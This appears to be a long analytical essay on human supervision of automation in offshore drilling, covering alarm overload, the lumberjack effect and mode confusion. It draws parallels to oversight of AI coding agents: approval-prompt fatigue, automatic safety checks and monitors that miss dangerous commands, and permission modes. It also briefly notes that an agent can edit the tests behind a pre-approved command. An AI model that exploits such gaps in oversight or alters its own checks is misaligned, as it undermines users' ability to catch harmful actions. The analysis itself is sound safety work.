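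An experiment at Idaho National Laboratory gives an example of the trade-off. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015), 16 laboratory employees ran a simulated chemical plant at four levels of automation after a day of training. Every 20-minute run included both planned production changes and pump faults, some of which gave no explicit warning. The table gives the average number of seconds the plant was outside its limits in the minute after each event.

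| Level of automation | After a planned change | After a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Computer proposes, person approves | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Person chooses which parts to automate | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Fully automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 |

This is the lumberjack pattern, but it's less clear that the participants had lost track of the plant. When questioned about the previous three minutes during a freeze in the simulation, they scored almost the same in manual mode (5.81 out of 6) and automatic mode (5.73). In automatic mode, they also had to switch the faulty pump to manual before they could correct it, so some of the extra 11 seconds may have gone to taking over the pump rather than noticing the fault.

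The automation also prevented more time outside the plant's limits than it added. Over the minutes before, during and after a planned change, the plant was outside its limits for a total of 24.5 seconds in manual mode and 5.5 seconds in automatic mode. That is 19 seconds less per change, compared with 11 seconds more per fault, and faults were far more common in this experiment than in any real plant. The balance could be different for a well, where a few bad minutes during a kick can matter more than years of smooth drilling.

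#### The nuclear simulator study

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed realistic procedures using a computerized system with a manual version and three degrees of automation. More automation did not reduce workload or worsen performance after a failure, and situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

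Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, for five reasons:

- **What failed.** A valve in the plant failed to close, while the automated procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation itself.
- **How the study measured awareness.** Operators rated how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
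- **What the operators reported.** Their own ratings of being "out of the loop" did follow the lumberjack pattern, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- **Sample size.** Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- **No baseline.** The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The small sample is the most damaging point, because the main finding is that no difference appeared. The objection about the valve matters less for drilling, where a driller can face a situation close to the one the nuclear crews faced. If an automatic system signals the BOP to close and a valve sticks, the automation has worked, but the driller still has to notice that the equipment has failed.

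Another problem is that every scenario in the nuclear study included a valve that stayed open, so after the first one the crews probably expected another. The Idaho participants also knew that faults were coming, about two per run. We can't learn much from either experiment about a failure that comes after months of correct operation, and it's hard to imagine an affordable experiment that could test this.

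Jamieson and Skraaning have argued elsewhere for learning from realistic simulators, in which they have worked for about twenty years, and they doubt the predictive value of general models. Other research on complex work doesn't settle the matter. In an experiment with automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants, Tao (2021) found good performance and a lower workload but reduced situation awareness. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that in railway signalling, workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation. However, a disrupted timetable isn't a failure of the automation, so this is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

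The trade-off seems real in simple laboratory tasks but seems unproven for experts doing realistic tasks. For automated well control, it would be prudent to assume the trade-off exists until someone tests drillers with a detector that fails without warning.

#### Not looking and not recognizing

Research on driving helps separate the two ways of missing a failure. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers of automated cars who turned to other tasks had worse situation awareness than manual drivers. Adaptive cruise control only regulates speed and distance, so the driver still has to watch the road, whereas a highly automated car lets the driver look away. This suggests that much of the loss comes from how people use the attention that automation frees. The evidence on partly automated cars is less consistent. *Effect of Partially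 Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that only some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

A driller has many tasks besides monitoring the well. If the driller uses the attention freed by automation to watch the drill floor, the crew there may be safer while the well gets less scrutiny. A study that measures only kick detection would show worse performance and miss any improvement in crew safety.

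### How people watch AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed large-scale data on how people use the AI agent Claude Code, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work also grew, from at least about 25 minutes in late September to more than 45 minutes in early January, though the typical stretch was still only about 45 seconds.

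Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. So although experienced users seem to trust the agent more, they may not be checking it less. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

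This may well be right, but the interruption rate is a poor measure of vigilance. Someone who approves every step can stop a bad action by refusing it, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had what they needed. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform the agent in roughly 3% of turns, but the data don't show how many errors they missed.

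People also seem to check less when checking is harder. On Anthropic's interface for developers, 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. An AI model made these classifications, and it had no access to any review that took place outside the data. The agent makes up for some of this by asking questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but that only helps with problems it recognizes.

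Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so interventions would likely fall even if users stayed perfectly attentive, but they would also likely fall if users stopped paying attention. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from usage data without an independent count of the errors.

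Most of these figures predate auto mode becoming the default, so unattended work is probably more common now. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so a user can have many uneventful sessions within a few months.

#### A controlled test of error detection

Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous action by planting one, in a study it published along with the new default. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

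Testers had to respond to the command on the screen, but they could do so without reading it, and the published results don't include reading times or eye movements. The decline during a session suggests that testers read less, since there is no obvious reason they would get worse at understanding commands within an hour or two. If so, the number who read carefully fell by about 70%. The low rate at the start is harder to interpret. Most testers may already have been clicking without reading, or many may have read the command and not seen the danger.

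The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the study supported its decision to replace manual approval with an automatic check. That check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those, about 5%. These 116 are the failures a human supervisor would have to catch if the automatic check handled the rest. The testers were not relying on an automatic check at the time, so their 5% doesn't include any loss of vigilance from trusting one. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a person reviewing what it let through would have caught very little in this test.

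## Alarm overload

An alarm can prompt a driller who has stopped checking the flow readings to look at them again, but every alarm takes time to read and judge. If nearly all of them turn out to mean nothing, a sensible driller will assume the next one means nothing too. A driller may therefore respond to few alarms, even on a rig that has one for every known danger.

### From threshold to response

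A mud tank alarm relies on a sensor that measures the level in the tank. When the level rises above a threshold, software shows a message on the driller's screen, usually with a sound. The driller has to notice it, work out whether it means a kick or just a crew member moving mud, choose an action and carry it out in time. Industrial guidelines usually define an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response.

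Many alarms don't meet that definition because they require no action from the operator. For example, a driller who has just stopped a pump doesn't need a message that it has stopped.

Some alarms are useful one at a time but not when many arrive within minutes. If a hydraulic unit loses pressure, all the machines it drives may report faults, and the driller has to find the original fault among them. A single sensor can also fill the alarm list if its reading hovers around the threshold and the alarm keeps switching on and off.

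A standing alarm, by contrast, stays on for so long, perhaps because a machine is waiting for a spare part, that the driller learns nothing new from it. A new alarm is harder to spot in a list with sixty old ones. The driller may also miss a later event that would have triggered the same alarm, because an alarm that is already on can't come on again.

Finally, several systems may alert the driller to the same event. Embergsrud (2026) found in *Rapport om alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin*, a report for Havtil on alarm systems in drillers' cabins, that most cabins have one drilling control system, but some have as many as five complex control systems. The BOP and the choke often have their own alarm systems, and cabins also have between two and eight monitoring systems for things like gas, mud and video. These systems come from different suppliers, look different and are poorly integrated,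 so one change in pressure may well produce two or three alarms under different names.

### How many alarms a person can handle

Two guidelines dominate. EEMUA 191 comes from a British association of equipment users and first appeared in 1999. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and the international standard IEC 62682 largely follows it. Their main benchmarks, per operator, are:

| Measure | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 |
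|---|---|---|
| Average rate of new alarms | 1 per 10 minutes is very likely acceptable; 5 per 10 minutes is likely too demanding | About 1 per 10 minutes is very likely acceptable; about 2 is the most a person can manage |
| Flood | Up to 10 alarms in the 10 minutes after a major upset should be manageable | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, which should happen less than about 1% of the time |
| Standing alarms (over 24 hours) | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 5 |

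The limits reflect how much work an alarm involves. If a driller needs 30 seconds to read and judge each one (an invented figure), two alarms in ten minutes take up one minute, and twenty take up all ten, leaving no time to drill.

These numbers may not suit drilling. They come from process plants on land, where an operator mostly keeps one plant steady. Drillers run machines that pass pipe to each other, and their work alternates between quiet periods and many simultaneous operations. Embergsrud says other limits might fit a driller's cabin better and leaves it to the companies to find them. None of the companies told Havtil they had looked into it. Most use looser limits than those in the guidelines, without any analysis to justify them.

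### What Havtil found in drillers' cabins

In 2024 Havtil audited all 42 drillers' cabins on the Norwegian shelf, which were run by 10 contractors. The auditors reviewed documents and met some of the companies, but they didn't watch drillers at work. They asked for a year and a half of alarm data, which was available for only about 24% of the cabins, or roughly ten.

The worst measured rate is in Havtil's *Rapport etter tilsyn med Odfjell Drilling* (2024), which covers five rigs. Havtil's *Rapport etter tilsyn med Saipem* (2024) and Havtil's *Rapport etter tilsyn med COSL* (2024) cover one rig each. These are the figures for rigs that exceeded their own companies' limits in 2023 and 2024:

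| Rig | New alarms per 10 minutes (average) | Standing alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deepsea Aberdeen | About 30 | 40 to 70 |
| Deepsea Nordkapp | About 13 | 40 to 80, then 30 in April 2024 |
| Scarabeo 8 | About 13 | 50 to 70 |
| COSL Promoter | No figure | 60 to 70 |
| Deepsea Yantai | No figure | About 40 |

On Deepsea Aberdeen, an alarm arrived every 20 seconds on average, or about 2,160 times in a 12-hour shift. Under Odfjell's own rules, 5 alarms in 10 minutes is unmanageable. On three of these rigs, the average number of alarms in ten minutes met the ISA definition of an alarm flood.

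Nobody can consider each of 2,160 alarms in a shift. The driller and assistant driller share an alarm system, so each may be responsible for only some of them, and many are probably repeats. Still, the rigs kept drilling, so the crews must have learned which alarms to ignore. That habit may work well on most days. The contractors reported few incidents that they could link directly to alarms, although crews did overlook some, especially during alarm floods. The low number of reported incidents isn't very reassuring, because a company that doesn't keep alarm statistics will also struggle to tell whether alarms contributed to an incident.

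The table includes only contractors that measured their alarms, and Havtil gave numbers where a rig broke the company's limits, so it doesn't describe a typical rig. Odfjell's other two rigs had no such breach. Most of the cabins with data met their own limits for new alarms. Standing alarms were the more common problem, even though some companies allow as many as 80 low-priority ones. In the talk *Tilsyn med alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin*, Dørum, one of the auditors, sums up the audits more harshly, saying that most of the companies that tracked the alarm load exceeded their own limits.

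Most rigs have no alarm figures to put in the table. Havtil's *Revidert rapport etter tilsyn med Noble Drilling Norge* (2025) found that Noble had set limits on the number of alarms but did not routinely check whether it met them. When Noble counted the alarms by hand for the audit, both new and standing alarms exceeded the limits. Some of the four rigs in Havtil's *Rapport etter tilsyn med Transocean* (2024) had software that could produce the statistics, but Transocean didn't use it for this. Havtil's *Rapport etter tilsyn med Seadrill* (2024) found no such software on either of the company's two rigs.

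The fixed platforms did worse than the floating rigs. On a fixed platform the oil company owns the drilling equipment and a contractor runs it, and Embergsrud suspects that neither was sure who should look after the alarms. Havtil ordered the contractor Archer to set limits suited to each platform and make sure drillers can understand and process alarms in time. KCA Deutag and Odfjell Platform Drilling received similar orders, all with a deadline of 1 September 2025. Together these three companies ran all 24 fixed cabins in the audit. The 2026 report draws on the same audits, so it can't show whether the orders helped.

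Automation can add to the alarm load, because systems such as NOVOS and Drilltronics, which automate parts of drilling, have their own alarms or messages. Odfjell had made such upgrades on Deepsea Nordkapp and Deepsea Yantai without analysing how they would affect the people in the cabin. Only 13 of the 42 cabins had a human-factors analysis from after the rig went into operation. In data from ten installations, the alarm load also seemed slightly higher when crews were pulling pipe out of the hole or lowering it in than when they were drilling. That is unfortunate if it holds more widely, because half of the kicks in the deepwater count happened during such trips.

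Ships have similar alarm problems, and the data on them are better. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analysed more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 vessels. It reports that one large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, while its engineering officers had estimated 22. This suggests that asking a crew about the alarm load is a poor substitute for counting alarms. People may not register alarms they have learned to ignore.

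### Why most kick alarms can be false

Suppose a rig has one kick in 200 shifts. Its detector catches 95% of kicks and raises one false alarm per shift. (These figures are invented.) Over 200 shifts, the driller gets 200 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones:

chance that an alarm is real = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 200) = 0.47%, or about 1 in 212

Kicks are so rare that even a decent detector with a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Catching every kick would barely help, because only 1 alarm in 201 would be real. Keeping detection at 95% but cutting false alarms to one every ten shifts would make 1 alarm in 22 real.

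The easiest way to cut false alarms is to raise the threshold, but then the detector misses more kicks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more seriously the driller takes the remaining alarms. In this example, all the figures for detection and response are again invented:

| False alarms | Kicks that set off the alarm | Alarms that are real | Driller responds in time | Kicks caught in time |
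|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per shift | 95% | 1 in 212 | 50% | 48% |
| 1 per 10 shifts | 90% | 1 in 23 | 80% | 72% |
| 1 per 50 shifts | 75% | 1 in 6 | 90% | 68% |

The most sensitive setting does worst here, although it looks best if the company tests only the detector. The highest threshold isn't best either, because drillers can't respond to events that don't trigger an alarm. To choose a good setting, a company would need to know how its own drillers respond at different false alarm rates, which it can't learn without recording alarms.

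A higher threshold often delays the alarm rather than preventing it, because an unchecked kick keeps growing. In the simulated kick described earlier, the tanks gained about 4 barrels in less than a minute. Raising the threshold by a few barrels may delay the alarm only briefly in a kick that fast, but could delay it much longer in a slow one.

An automatic shut-in system would keep responding however many alarms were false, so at the first setting it would act on 95% of kicks, but it would also close the well unnecessarily once per shift. The crew would probably turn it off. Better measurements are better than a different threshold because they can reduce both false alarms and missed kicks. The combined detection system from Louisiana State University seems to do this, though so far only in tests.

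### Predicting who will respond wrongly

If alarm overload leads to mistakes, a computer might be able to predict them from the operator's behaviour. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues tried this in *Managing the unexpected* (2025) with 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. Each volunteer faced three faults, the third with an alarm flood. One group had the basic system. A second had alarms ranked by importance, a third also had procedures on the screen instead of on paper, and a fourth also had an AI system that detected the fault and suggested what to do.

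The researchers analysed 87 of the participants. They used simulator logs to train a statistical model to distinguish successful responses from errors. The model classified 89.5% of responses correctly and detected 77.8% of the errors. Always guessing "no error" would have been right about 72% of the time, because errors made up 28% of the test cases.

The experiment's 28% error rate is far higher than any working control room could tolerate. The model wrongly flagged about 6% of the successful responses. If, hypothetically, only 1 response in 100 were an error, about 12% of the model's warnings would be right, compared with 84% in the experiment. Most warnings would then be false, so a supervisor of control room operators would have an alarm problem too.

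The number of alarms during a fault was the best single predictor of error, while the speed of the operator's first reaction had no predictive value. This doesn't show that alarms cause errors, because an operator who handles a fault badly lets the plant drift further from normal, which sets off more alarms. In the flood scenario, an error was defined as a high temperature alarm going off. The count also covers the whole scenario, so the model didn't necessarily predict the error before it happened.

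The comparison between groups is more useful for choosing a remedy. In the flood, people with ranked alarms made fewer errors than those without, despite facing about the same number of alarms. In the Bayesian model, the chance of success was 52% with ranking and 22% without. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the difference was only moderately significant (p = 0.034) and the researchers tested dozens of differences, some of which would appear significant by chance. Their second model, a logistic regression, showed a smaller improvement, from 31% to 38%.

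AI support helped people react and recover faster in the two simpler scenarios, but it made little measurable difference in the alarm flood. The Bayesian model placed the AI group below the group with ranked alarms and paper procedures, while the logistic regression placed it first. The groups had about 21 people each, which is too few to tell which result is right.

### Approval prompts as alarms

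When an AI agent asks permission before every action, its prompts work as an alarm that never misses a dangerous action but is almost always false. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure), a prompt is even less likely to signal real danger than the kick alarm that is real 1 time in 212.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the planted command less often the later it came, much as we would expect from the driller's case. Experienced users often let the agent run without manual approval, which removes the alarm altogether.

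The automatic check that now replaces most prompts did far better. But the planted commands were all dangerous, so they don't show how often the check stops harmless work, which matters just as much. The table applies the catch rates from the experiment (13.6% for people, 89% for the check) to 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, with invented rates for false alarms:

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions flagged | Flags that are real |
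|---|---|---|---|
| User approves everything by hand | 14 | 99,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Automatic check, 1% false alarms | 89 | 999 | 1 in 12 |
| Automatic check, 0.1% false alarms | 89 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

The check does better in both versions, but 11 dangerous actions still get through. Keeping the large number of manual prompts as well would add very little, because the testers refused so few of the commands the check missed. The two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

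The check could also pass the actions it flags to the user instead of blocking them. The user would then get about 1,090 prompts instead of 100,000 in the 1% case. To stop as many dangerous actions as before, they would have to refuse only 15.3% of the dangerous ones they see, up from 13.6%. That seems easy when 1 prompt in 12 involves a dangerous action, but they would have to refuse every dangerous action flagged to match a check that blocks on its own. Asking a person makes sense mainly where wrongly blocking work causes serious problems, or where the person has information the check lacks, such as whether a client has agreed to a deletion.

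Warnings that arrive after the fact have the same weakness. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, one of them harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (invented figures again). The security team would get about 100 false warnings a day and roughly one real one. At ten minutes per warning, reviewing them would take nearly 17 hours a day, and the team would be strongly tempted to skim.

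### What the remedies can hide

Ranking alarms by priority helps only if people can see the ranks. The Norwegian regulator, then called Ptil, audited Scarabeo 8 in 2016. Ptil's *Tilsyn med alarmbelastning i borekabin* (2016) found that the alarm log had three priority levels, but the screens in the cabin showed every new alarm in red. The system could also send each alarm to the person responsible for it, but nobody used this function.

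Even a visible ranking of alarms reflects what the designers expected. A small change in return flow may deserve a low rank on most days but the highest rank when it signals a kick. If high-priority alarms become standing alarms, as they did on some installations in the 2024 audits, crews may learn to ignore them too. Risk ratings for an agent's actions have the same limits. For example, deleting a folder of temporary files can look routine even when the folder holds someone's only copy of a file.

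Grouping puts related alarms under one heading, so that a failed hydraulic unit produces one line instead of thirty. This works well when there is one fault. If a second, unrelated fault happens in the same minute, the driller may assume that its alarm belongs to the first. Approving an agent's whole plan at once has a similar tradeoff. The user reads one page instead of forty prompts, but a step listed as "clean up the database" doesn't specify which tables the agent will delete.

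Suppression hides more, because the alarm never appears. Suppressing an alarm is sometimes right, for instance when a machine is out of service and its alarms mean nothing. But people tend to suppress whatever annoys them and then forget they did. On Deepwater Horizon, the crew had set the general alarm not to sound automatically, and a technician later testified that they did this to avoid waking people for false alarms. Havtil asked the contractors how many alarms they hide, and Embergsrud writes that it received no data. Yet the document lists in the Saipem and COSL audits include summaries of "shelved" alarms, which usually means alarms an operator has temporarily hidden.

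For the user of an agent, the equivalent is a rule that approves a type of command in advance. Even a rule that lets the agent run the project's tests carries risk, because the agent can also edit the tests, and the same command may then do something quite different a month after the user approved it.

Of the ways to reduce alarms, fixing the causes of false ones hides the least information from operators. In a pilot project on a cruise ship, engineers corrected badly installed valves, replaced faulty sensors and tuned existing systems. According to Riviera, the number of alarms fell by almost 50% in six months without any new technology. This approach takes steady work and may not be enough. After a similar reduction, a ship with 105 alarms an hour would still have more than 50, well above the Lloyd's Register benchmark of fewer than 30 cited in MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload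 is Undermining Safety at Sea*.

With an agent, the closest thing to fixing the valve is to let it work on a copy of the files, without access to email or the internet. Most approval prompts become unnecessary, because most mistakes can't do lasting damage. The main risk then comes when the user copies the work back, which calls for one careful review instead of several hundred quick approvals. That review can also fail, especially if the changes are long, but at least the user knows when to pay attention.

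## Mode confusion

Mode confusion is a supervisor's false belief about which state or configuration the automation is in. It can lead a driller to misjudge a well even while watching every reading. Pilots have had this problem for decades, and Iversen, Gressgård and colleagues (2013) warned in *Drilling Automation* that drillers could have it too as rigs became more automated.

The simplest cause is an unnoticed mode change. If a sensor failure returns an automatic choke to manual control, a driller watching the drill floor may wait for corrections that the choke no longer makes. But an operator can also become mistaken about the mode when it has not changed.

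### New mud, old settings

In the example from Iversen and colleagues, an automatic system limits the flow from the pumps so that the pressure in the well doesn't crack the rock. The crew switches to heavier mud, but nobody enters the new mud's properties into the system. The driller relies on the system to limit the flow, and the rock cracks.

Suppose the well is 10,000 feet deep and the mud weight goes from 10 to 11 pounds per gallon. The mud column then presses on the bottom with an extra 0.052 × 1 × 10,000 = 520 psi, which the controller doesn't know about. If the rock cracks at 5,900 psi and the moving mud adds 400 psi of friction (both invented figures), the controller's calculation and the real well differ like this:

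| | Controller's calculation | Real well |
|---|---|---|
| Mud column | 5,200 psi | 5,720 psi |
| Friction | 400 psi | 400 psi |
| Pressure at the bottom | 5,600 psi | 6,120 psi |
| Compared with the limit | 300 psi below | 220 psi above |

With the right mud weight, the controller would have slowed the pumps until friction fell below 180 psi.

The mistake takes a while to show because the new mud first travels down inside the drill pipe, while the pressure on the rock depends on the mud in the gap outside it. The pressure passes the limit only when the heavy mud has come around the bit and risen about 5,770 feet (300 ÷ 0.052). That could easily be half an hour after the driller should have entered the new weight. If the crew had switched to lighter mud instead, the real pressure would have ended up 520 psi below the controller's figure, which could cause a kick.

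Whether the driller has to enter anything depends on the system. According to the trade publication Midstream Business, more advanced managed pressure drilling systems automatically adjust the pressure for changes in the mud, but most systems described as automated largely work at a lower level, monitoring the well and advising the operator. A driller who changes rigs could therefore wrongly assume that the new rig's system works like the old one's.

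John Thorogood, a drilling consultant who co-wrote the 2013 paper, expected more trouble of this kind. *A Driller's View of the Cross-over between Aviation and Drilling* (Thorogood, 2014) lists database upkeep among the problems that come with more complex automation, along with opaque decisions and conflicts over authority. Aircraft systems work as an integrated whole, whereas a rig has limited integration and regularly changes suppliers.

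A conflict over authority can be dangerous even when the human and the automation have the same goal. Iversen and colleagues cite a JAS Gripen fighter jet that crashed on a test flight in the 1980s because the pilot tried to correct an instability while the computer was also correcting it. On a rig, a driller who sees that the pressure is 200 psi too low might speed up the pumps while an automatic choke closes for the same reason. If each adds 200 psi, the pressure ends up 200 psi too high, and both may then overcorrect in the other direction.

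### Searching for disagreements

Engineers can look for such cases before anyone operates the system. Iversen and colleagues developed a method that uses model checking, in which a computer program explores everything a simplified system can do. The engineer describes the system as a state machine, which is a list of possible states and the events that lead from one to another. The program begins at the starting state and tries every event from each state it reaches until no new states appear. In each state, it checks whether a chosen condition holds.

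*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) explains how to apply model checking to a person's beliefs. The engineer writes a second state machine for what the operator thinks is happening and runs it alongside the first. The program checks whether the two always agree and, if they don't, prints the sequence of events that led to the disagreement.

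The mud example can be modeled with three variables: the weight of the mud in the gap, the weight the controller uses, and the weight the driller thinks it uses. In this model, the driller believes the controller always uses the weight of the mud now in the gap. To keep the model small, we also assume that new mud fills the gap all at once. The table shows three possible designs, each with all three variables starting at 10 pounds per gallon.

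| Design | Event | Mud in the gap | Controller uses | Driller thinks it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | New mud arrives | 11 | **10** | **11** |
| Pumps locked until the driller enters the new weight | Driller enters weight | 10 | **11** | **10** |
| | New mud arrives | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Controller also tracks the mud's position | Driller enters weight | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | New mud arrives | 11 | 11 | 11 |

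The first design fails after one event. Locking the pumps to repair it creates a new disagreement, because the controller includes the heavy mud's weight in the gap while the mud is still on its way down the pipe. If the controller also runs a choke, it could open the choke to remove 520 psi that isn't there yet and let in a kick. The third design has no disagreement because the controller calculates the new mud's arrival from the pumped volume.

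A person can check a model this small by hand, but a model with twenty settings and several controllers has too many combinations for that.

#### The captain who climbed too far

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One captain was climbing to 5,000 feet with the "capture" function armed to stop the climb at that altitude. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off, and with capture disarmed, nothing limited the climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain intervened. The only sign that capture was off had been a blank space on a display where a label used to be.

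Rushby described the autopilot with two variables and the pilot's belief with one. The pilot believes capture stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot turns it off. The program found the captain's sequence of events in 0.24 seconds.

Leveson and Palmer had studied the same autopilot by hand and proposed a repair. When Rushby added it to the model, the program found a new surprise, in which an instruction to hold the current altitude would also disarm capture. Undoing that part of the repair exposed a third problem, which occurred when the pilot pressed the capture button a second time. After one more change, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no error.

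Rushby then modeled a forgetful pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed, which caused numerous errors. To correct this, he added a light that showed whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief then matched the machine's state after each action, although the two could still differ briefly between actions.

A simulator test with real pilots covers only a few sequences of events. The search covers all of them, but only for a simplified machine and a guess at what the pilot believes. Rushby didn't know whether the model matched the real autopilot, and the method can't detect that a pilot is too busy to look at the light.

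Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais did test such predictions on people in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*. They used a related kind of model to find three situations in which a hidden mode change would make the autopilot work against the pilot, then put ten pilots through all three in a simulator. Eight pilots didn't notice the first conflict, which could have led to a collision. All ten noticed the other two, but three handled the second one wrongly, and only one reported understanding what the autopilot had done in the third. The group was small, but the result suggests that analysing a model can find problems that real operators would have.

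### Evidence from drilling

Later authors cite Iversen and colleagues for the broader claim that more automation goes with more human error. *Automatisering og autonome systemer* (2020), which the research institute SINTEF and a Norwegian university wrote for the regulator Havtil, says that the results "indicated" such a link. In *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (2023), Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen call it a correlation found in simulations. All three worked on the 2020 report, so the two citations aren't independent.

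The abstract of the 2013 paper is more modest, saying that the paper describes how modes and levels of automation "may influence" an operator's performance and risk of error, and that the researchers ran test cases in a purpose-built virtual environment. Establishing a correlation would require counting the errors people make at several levels of automation, and neither of the later works reports such counts. The link is plausible, but for now it is better to cite the paper for its method and examples.

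#### A drop in automation when trouble starts

In the master's thesis *The Influence of Automation on Human Error in Managed Pressure Drilling*, Grebstad (2014) examined who does what when an MPD system from the oilfield service company Halliburton gets into difficulty. The scenario was lost circulation, in which mud drains into cracks in the rock.

During normal drilling, the system controls the choke and a pump that supplies extra pressure. Grebstad classifies this as "management by delegation", where people set the goals and the machine carries out the work. During lost circulation, people operate the same equipment by hand, with some assistance. So the crew loses much of the automation just as the well becomes harder to control.

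Duties also pass back and forth between the driller and a separate MPD operator. Each could believe that the other is filling the well. Grebstad examined what could go wrong at each step of the tasks. An error by either person could leave too little mud in the well and start a kick. Grebstad found no clear instruction on when to close the BOP, but had too little time and information to confirm that none existed.

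This kind of analysis identifies possible errors but can't show how often crews make them. Grebstad recommended roughly the existing level of automation, with automatic control during drilling and people able to intervene when something abnormal happens.

Crews guard against some of this confusion by calling out changes. Before they add a length of pipe, the driller calls "pumps off" and shuts the pumps down only after the MPD operator repeats it. This works for changes that one of them starts, but an automatic mode change goes unannounced unless the system signals it clearly.

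Handal, Øie and Lundteigen note in *Risk assessment targets well control functions of MPD operations* that the well has to return from MPD to conventional operation if the primary barrier fails. The crew then has to stop relying on a choke that has been correcting the pressure for them.

#### Three suppliers, three kinds of screen

Holen and colleagues interviewed 27 people involved in two drilling automation projects, including staff from oil companies, rigs and equipment suppliers. In one case, the screens in the cabin came from one supplier, the automatic process control from another and a robotic system from a third, each with its own logic and design. Interviewees said this contributed to confusion, especially when alarms went off. Suppliers had little interest in cooperating because their designs were commercial property. One of the projects tried to use a single supplier, and interviewees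 thought this had made the system less complex.

Interviewees also described automatic systems that switched themselves off when they reached their operating limits. The driller then had to decide what to do next without having followed what the system was doing. The interviewees didn't expect automation to help much with that decision any time soon. At other times, crews switched off systems that could have handled the operation, perhaps because they didn't understand them or didn't trust them.

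The interviews don't show how often any of this happens, and two projects can't represent the whole industry. But the interviews are consistent with Havtil's audit of the rig Transocean Enabler, which found crews largely unaware of the risks of switching modes.

A better display could give drillers time to prepare for the automatic switch-offs by showing when the system is close to its limit. The 2020 report, following Endsley, recommends that displays show the current mode and the system's limits, and alert the operator when a change between automatic and manual control is necessary. In an approach called safe mode management, the automation stabilizes the operation before it hands over control.

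We know less about which displays work in practice. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviews 103 publications. Most displays name the mode in words, and the words differ between systems. The reviewers concluded that it is hard to add information without overloading the user, and they saw more promise in displays that predict what the automation will do. Most of the studies were done in simulators or laboratories. The reviewers found only one that followed people in everyday use for a long time, a six-month study of Tesla drivers.

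### Which mode is the agent in?

The permission modes of an AI agent give its user plenty of chances to make the same mistakes. These are the main ones in Claude Code, with a wrong belief that each could invite:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | Possible wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files, and run commands the user has approved in advance | It will ask before every command |
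| Accept edits | Edit files as well | An edit can't do harm until the user runs something |
| Plan | Read files and propose a plan | It stays read-only after the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Most actions, after an automatic check | It will ask before anything serious |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | The automatic check still applies |

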